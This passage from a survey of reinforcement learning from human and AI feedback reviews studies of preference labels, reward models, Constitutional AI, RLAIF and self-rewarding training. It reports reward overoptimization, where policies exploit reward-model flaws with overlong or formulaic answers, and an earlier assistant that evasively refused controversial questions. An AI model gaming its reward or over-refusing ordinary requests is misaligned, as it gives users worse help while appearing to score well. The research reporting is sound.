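The practical case for comparisons is stronger. Standardizing each person's scores works only if each person scores enough texts and everyone gets a similar mix of good and bad ones. In a comparison, the same person judges both texts at the same time, so a rater's harshness cancels out. Scores also tend to bunch at the top, as they did at eBay, which makes it hard to tell which of two good answers is better. Finally, training needs only the differences between rewards for the same prompt.

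A reward model loses some accuracy when it turns people's choices between outputs into a separate score for each output. In *SLiC-HF*, a model that read two summaries side by side predicted people's choices correctly 73.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a reward model that scored each summary separately.

### Learning to summarize

Labels could be poor even when they came from comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, labelers picked the best of four texts, so guessing would match the researchers' choice 25% of the time. The labelers matched it only 46% of the time for summaries and 38% for continuing a text in a positive tone.

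Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, blamed the earlier study's weak summaries on a mismatch between the labelers, who had liked them, and the researchers, who had not. The new study, also at OpenAI, used Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written. It put much more effort into training and managing the labelers, who first practiced on examples that the researchers had already judged. The researchers paid them by the hour instead of per item, let them ask questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers.

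For each comparison, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which helped reveal ambiguous wording. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and with how much confidence. The reward model learned only from the choice, not the confidence rating. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

On one subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest pairs and least skilled labelers to 85% for the easiest pairs and most skilled ones. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from overlooked details.

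A majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and removing labelers with poor agreement did not help. As in the translation study, having more labels helped at least as much as having cleaner ones.

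Language models first learned to imitate the posters' summaries and were then trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The main test was how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. After both stages, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) won 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large that had only learned by imitation won 43%.

A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did even better. Its summaries were longer, and people tend to prefer longer summaries because they can include more. After a statistical correction for length, people still preferred the policy's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of the policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained by imitation.

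The study does not show whether comparisons are a better use of people's time than written examples. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not also have labelers spend that long writing high-quality summaries for a model to imitate, so the imitation models had to learn from whatever summaries Reddit users had written.

However, the reward model was clearly better than ROUGE. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one that either the reward model or ROUGE scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. Choosing by ROUGE improved the summaries less, and the improvement peaked sooner. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time when both summaries came from imitation models. This fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from a policy trained on human feedback, while the reward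 models still matched labelers' preferences 62% of the time.

Training on ROUGE had rewarded earlier summarizers for resembling reference summaries, and these references were part of the problem. For news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, even after a correction for length. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers had rated the reference much worse. In 13 it omitted a key point, often because the writer expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article.

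The reward model also had a weakness in judging shorter summaries. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The model did better when the people in a summary were swapped, scoring the correct version higher 97% of the time.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the same method from summarizing, a single task with fairly clear standards, to almost anything customers asked of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. They called the result InstructGPT.

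OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful text. The contractors first wrote example answers to train GPT-3, then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine, and is much faster than judging each pair separately.

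These comparisons overlap, because each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even for training the 175-billion-parameter policy, because larger reward models were sometimes unstable.

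People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time at the largest size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of the improvement came from training InstructGPT to imitate the contractors' answers. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model trained only this way about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

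Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks. People preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the collections' focus on tasks that automated metrics can score easily, such as classifying text or answering factual questions. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

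The labels reflected OpenAI's choices as well as the contractors' tastes. For potentially harmful requests, for example, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The contractors also had to guess what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with a specific group of people, mainly the labelers and the researchers, and not with human values in general.

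### What 73% agreement means

The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular people by splitting the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out labelers 69.6%.

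An accuracy of 72% sounds mediocre, but no reward model could get close to 100%. Suppose that for every pair of answers the same share p of people prefers the more popular one. Two random people agree if both choose it, with probability p², or if both choose the other, with probability (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% therefore means

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p ≈ 0.84. The best possible model always names the more popular answer, and it would match a randomly chosen rater 84% of the time.

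Agreement varies between real pairs, which lowers the best possible accuracy. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on some pairs and the rest are toss-ups. Overall agreement of 73% would then require 46% of pairs to be unanimous and 54% to be toss-ups, and the best possible accuracy would be 0.46 + 0.54/2, or 73%. Any other mixture with the same overall agreement gives a maximum between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore anywhere from just below the best possible accuracy to about 12 points below it, and the published figures aren't enough to determine where in that range it fell.

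Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so after correcting for chance, 73% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.46. That is well above the 0.24 for students comparing translations, but below 0.667. The labels were still good enough to train on because much of this noise averages out. Later studies examined the biases labelers share and how stable people's preferences are.

### Past the peak

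Stiennon and colleagues also tested how much training against an earlier version of their reward model would improve summaries. They trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. A little training improved the summaries. With more, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

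A precise curve would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized answers against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score every answer without more human labels, they could see exactly when its scores stopped rising and began to fall.

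They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward, R, followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the very start, where its slope would be infinite.

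For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take around 200 billion, too many to generate in practice. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Ordinary training can move a policy much further than sampling can, because each update starts from the previously updated policy.

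Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data improved results substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not exploit the reward model noticeably more, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

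In these experiments, the KL penalty was less useful than its place in the standard objective suggests. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, so adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Random errors in the reward cannot by themselves explain why quality falls. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of any increase in the score is an increase in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a rule that held for the training texts but fails elsewhere. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer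 answers far beyond the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

One remedy is to stop periodically, collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and train a new reward model. If the total distance d is split into k equal stages and the constants stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of β · d · log k. This is an extrapolation, not a measured result, and it must fail when the stages become very short.

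The curves show what happens when a small reward model imperfectly imitates a large one, but not what happens when labelers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, because the gold model is treated as always right. The gold model's actual errors may also resemble those of the smaller reward models, which come from the same family.

Methods such as DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, have a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, preferred the policy's answers, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the decline in quality is better established than its exact shape.

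Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They treat training as picking the best from a pile of texts whose quality follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, and the best of 2M random draws is at most about √(2 · log 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by little more than a third.

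The argument assumes that a label gives no information about texts outside the comparison, but real reward models generalize. The rule still fitted well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. It also held approximately when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They too used a reward model, with 70 billion parameters, in place of people, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

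## 2022 to 2024: replacing human raters with a language model

Like Gao and colleagues, chatbot developers needed more labels than they could afford to collect from people. By late 2022, language models followed written instructions well enough that a developer could ask one which of two answers was better. In the first large test, the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels only for harmfulness.

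### Constitutional AI

Crowdworkers had rewarded Anthropic's earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests, so it often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to fix this in *Constitutional AI*. A new objective would have required new human labels, and nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect. Bai and colleagues instead wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

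The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers prompt it to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy. They then prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking. The researchers repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful ones.

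The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference.

In the second stage, the newly trained model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle favors the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability the feedback model assigns to each option, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Training then proceeds as in RLHF.

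The method replaced people only in deciding which answer was less harmful. The reward model still learned about helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons, alongside 182,831 model-made comparisons of harmfulness. The starting model had also learned to be helpful from human labels, and people wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This made its choices more accurate, but the reasoning usually ended by naming one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of 4.6 and a label of 0.6 to one of 0.4, so the limit keeps the reward model from learning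 very large differences.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmfulness, and it was almost never evasive. However, the AI and human labels followed different instructions. In the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless, an instruction that the people who labeled the training data had not received. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from better instructions rather than a better judge.

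Written instructions are easy to change. With too much training, the policy became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage these overreactions, and the replies seemed to improve.

### Human and AI labels on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the direct comparison missing from the Anthropic study by training policies on the same tasks with either human or AI labels. One task was summarizing Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The other two were helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, using Anthropic's human comparisons. The policy was the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and the largest version produced the AI labels.

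The judge's prompt has up to four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The researchers take the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and apply a softmax, which exponentiates each and divides it by the sum of the two exponentials. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, with the rest on other tokens, the first summary gets 0.75. The researchers then swap the summaries and repeat the process, because the order can affect the choice. If the same summary now gets 0.55, its final label is the average, 0.65.

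To make the judge reason before its verdict, they first ask it to explain which summary is better on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then add its explanation to the prompt and read the two probabilities as before.

The reward model learns from these probabilities directly. If p is the label for the first text and d is its score minus the second text's, the loss is

loss = −p · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−d)

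A language model that replaces human raters can give a soft label, which is the probability p that one response is better than the other. The reward model's cross-entropy loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) equals p, where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's. For a label of 0.65, the best score difference is about 0.62. If the label recorded only which response was preferred, p would be 1, and a larger difference would always reduce the loss. Soft labels therefore let the reward model learn that some pairs are nearly tied.

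With the best prompts, the judge matched the human choice for 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpful dialogue pairs and 72.1% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the summary study. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because they kept only summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. Asking the judge for reasoning helped a little on summaries, but adding eight worked examples reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 sampled explanations also lowered agreement.

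Human evaluators then ranked the trained policies' outputs. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning. For summarization, that policy had learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. The corrected columns estimate what the result would have been if both outputs had been the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Corrected for length |
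|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Human and AI labels produced about equally good policies. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately and found 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the baseline's. However, this doesn't measure helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score very well.

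Reward models trained on AI labels were still worse at predicting human choices. On new summary pairs, a reward model trained on human labels picked the summary that people preferred 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Yet the resulting policies performed about equally well, so a reward model's accuracy on existing pairs may be a poor guide to its usefulness in training. In another experiment, a reward model trained on labels from a simpler prompt reached 77.9%, but evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with the more complex prompt's labels 59% of the time.

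Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with about $0.67 for a human label at the rates of Google's labeling service. The AI figure covers two passes, one for each order of the summaries, with 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning per pass. The comparison leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeling. The gap was more than tenfold, and by Lambert's estimates it had grown to a hundredfold or more by 2026.

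These results come from one small policy that generated fairly short texts. On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences collection, neither kind of label meaningfully improved the policy after the correction for length. The researchers also used a language model to help choose which saved version of each policy to send to the evaluators, so the RLHF policies also depended partly on AI judgment.

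### A judge no larger than the policy

The judge in the main experiments was much larger than the policy, so its labels might have helped simply by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. This judge was poor. It matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the summary in the same position after the two were swapped. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. After correction for length, both figures were 59%.

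Averaging over both orders probably helped, since a judge that always picks the second summary then gives both summaries the same score. Training the reward model may also have averaged out some of the judge's other inconsistencies, as it does with human labels. The reward model matched human choices 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge whose labels it was trained on, although the two were tested on different sets of pairs.

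They also tried removing the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each rollout from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

Suppose the judge gives one summary a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. Its expected score s is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Another summary with chances of 10%, 50% and 40% has an expected score of 7.3. Both have 7 as their most probable score, so using only that score would hide the difference. Lee and colleagues then rescale s to lie between −1 and 1. With a linear rescaling, the two rewards are about 0.36 and 0.40.

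Evaluators preferred summaries from direct RLAIF with the small judge to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those from the policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length). One likely reason is that a reward model is trained on the starting policy's outputs and becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem, but the judge has to score every rollout, which takes a lot of compute with a large model.

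For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. After direct RLAIF, the trained model's answers still beat the starting policy's 66% of the time. The starting policy could already give better answers than it usually did, and its own scores were good enough for training to make those answers more frequent.

Other researchers found uses for weaker judges. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, as the judge. The judge writes its own answer, criticizes the candidates with that answer as a reference, and then chooses between them under a principle as broad as "best for humanity". Policies trained on its labels improved significantly on standard tests. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024),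 a weak model learns from some labeled comparisons and then labels many more. This method depends less on a strong judge but still needs initial labels.

### Imitating the judge instead

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that most published gains from AI feedback came from using a strong model only to compare answers, when it could also have written them. Many open models had first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from comparisons made by the stronger GPT-4. Reinforcement learning seemed to help a lot, but it was the only step that used GPT-4.

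Sharma and colleagues compared AI feedback with direct imitation of GPT-4's answers, using the same set of prompts and several open models. For AI feedback, a model first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the rest. This could raise its win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone, but models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 provided both the answers to imitate and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. Results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

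The test should have favored AI feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, made the training comparisons and judged the final win rates. That makes the result more convincing, although no human evaluators checked it.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated one possible explanation with a simulation of 100 answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centered on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than training the student on comparisons of its own answers, because the student's samples contained too few good answers to reinforce. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the starting probabilities, so good answers that start out very rare become more likely only slowly.

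They did not extend the argument to human feedback, because people may choose better answers than they would write. Comparing two answers also takes people less effort than writing one, but it can take a language model more computation, because the model has to read both answers in full.

The objection applies to Lee and colleagues' main summary experiment. They did not train a policy to imitate summaries written by the large PaLM 2, and such a policy might have done as well as RLAIF. The experiment with the small judge only partly answers the objection. That judge was no larger than the policy, but the baseline was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and the small judge might have written better ones. Evaluators preferred the main RLAIF policy's summaries to the users' 79% of the time.

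The dialogue experiment is a better test because the judge was the starting policy. Imitating the judge would have meant training the model on answers it already gave, yet learning from the judge's scores improved it. So the gains from AI feedback can't always come from copying a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues' results are still good evidence that developers with a strong model should first try imitating it, and that comparing against a weakly trained baseline exaggerates the benefit of feedback. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that AI feedback could work well if the compared answers include good ones and the labels are accurate.

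### Self-rewarding training

In the experiments so far, the judge stayed fixed while the policy improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained one model to serve as both policy and judge, hoping that it would become a better judge as it became better at following instructions.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

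Each round then has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, giving up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal.

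The first model had learned only from the initial examples, and two rounds of self-judged training followed.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the initial examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have favored longer answers. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind test on 50 prompts, but length may have influenced them too.

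Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from human rankings. A model trained only on the human-written answers agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds added only three more percentage points.

Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that the initial examples contained little reasoning. They also expected the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of only the whole answer.

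A simpler version of the loop shows why it may level off. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes training in which the reward is the log-probability the model gives to its own answer, with no written judgment. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

new π(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, the first rises to 69% after one round and about 84% after two. This helps if the more probable answer is the better one, but otherwise it makes the worse answer more likely. A model that writes out a judgment may recognize a mistake in an answer it considered likely, but the judgment still adds no information from outside the model.

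### Combining human and AI labels

Human and AI labels have different errors, so a mixture might be better than either alone. Lee and colleagues added AI labels to the full set of human labels for summaries. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Perhaps the AI labels added little because the data already included tens of thousands of human labels.

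*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, starts with AI labels and adds a few human ones where they seem most useful. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labels all the pairs, and a reward model is trained on these labels. The researchers then look for pairs where the reward model disagrees, or only barely agrees, with the label it was trained on. These labels are more likely to be wrong because they don't fit the general pattern in the data. People relabel some of these pairs, and the researchers reverse the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model. They then train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI ones. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

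Xu and colleagues trained policies with DPO on four versions of the labels and measured how often each policy's answers beat those of the starting model. Human labels made up 6% of the mixed data for dialogue and 7% for summaries.

| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
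| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The same number of human labels helped much more on selected pairs than on random ones. AI labels alone did not improve dialogue, unlike in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models, prompts and training methods, so it is hard to say why. Combining AI labels with human labels on the selected pairs worked better than using only human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy human labels.

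These win rates come from judgments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people. The final reward models also predicted the human labels about 90% of the time, which is oddly high. For summaries, the rater agreement reported by Stiennon and colleagues would limit even a perfect model to about 83%. The labels that stood in for human judgment were therefore probably less noisy than ordinary ones, and the savings could be smaller with real annotators.

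The improvement depended on human labels. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds without any, the reward model's accuracy on dialogue rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% with human labels. Here too, relabeling its own data gave the model no information about where its original judge had been wrong.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a predictive model to choose which pairs humans should label. They collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 comparisons and trained the model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any given mixture of the two. The mixture with the best predicted performance produced better reward models than either source alone, and the method also worked on three other datasets. Human labels were especially useful for prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex intentions.

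Another approach is to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People also label 500 of these pairs, and on those the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. Subtracting this 10-point difference from the judge's rate on the whole set gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer 60% of the time. Adding more AI labels without the correction would only make the wrong figure of 70% more precise. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of correction to preference training and reports better results than simply pooling human and AI labels.

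The correction has limited benefit when the judge is poor. *ABC-Align* (2026), which also combines a few trusted labels with many AI ones, cites a 2025 proof of this limit. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. This matters most for the strongest models, because their developers have no better model to use as a judge.

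Developers can also mix sources during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, found that strong judges that reason before answering handle unfamiliar texts better than reward models trained on human preferences, but need too much compute to score every rollout. The researchers therefore use the judge only where the reward model is uncertain. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues report that many systems trained with AI feedback still keep some human supervision, because a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the policy learns.

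## 2023 to 2026: what human preference labels turned out to measure

Most methods for combining human and AI labels treat the human labels as the standard and correct the AI labels toward them. From 2023 onward, researchers examined the human labels more closely. Earlier studies had measured how much raters disagree (an alpha of 0.24 for students comparing translations, 73% raw agreement among InstructGPT's labelers) but had mostly not explained why.

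Suppose ten people compare two replies and seven choose reply A. Perhaps all ten would prefer A if they read closely, but three were careless. Perhaps seven like short replies, three like detailed ones, and everyone chose correctly by their own standards. Or perhaps nobody has a settled preference, and each person has a 70% chance of choosing A, depending on what they notice. The reward model gets the same ten labels in every case, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores A higher by the same amount, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

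If ten raters split seven to three because their values differ, all ten would repeat their choice when asked again. If they instead had no settled preferences and each picked the majority answer 70% of the time, each would repeat their choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Random slips 30% of the time would also give 58%, so distinguishing carelessness from a missing preference requires other evidence, such as whether raters converge when they have more time. Discussion resolved most disagreements among the researchers in OpenAI's summary study, but people can check a summary against the original post, and they have no similar reference for deciding whether a reply about politics is suitably neutral.

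More labels help with labeling mistakes, which average out, but they cannot resolve a difference in values. Training can also turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform outputs. If 60% of people prefer short replies and 40% prefer detailed ones, short replies get a reward 0.41 higher. For a policy that starts out equally likely to write either, the optimal-policy formula with β = 0.1 then gives short replies 98% of the time.

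If raters have no preference between two replies, the replies should get equal scores, and random choices will average out to that. But if something irrelevant, such as wording or a confident tone, pushes undecided raters toward the same reply, the scores will wrongly differ.

### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many preference labels have the same problem, especially on questions of value. They sort responses into four categories and treat each differently. The last column shows how they classified 44 cases in which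 someone gave very different scores to the same chatbot reply.

| Category | What happens | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question, interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or does not read carefully | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
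| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | Use for training | 1 |

The 44 cases come from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because a plain greeting gives nobody a reason for strong feelings. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this second case a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

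The researchers assigned these categories partly based on content, which helps explain why all the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The 44 cases include only scores at least 15 points apart. They show what kinds of inconsistency occur, but not how often people contradict themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how common inconsistency is by using software to find similar prompts rated by the same person and counting score differences of at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, they found such differences in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs, they found them in 55%.

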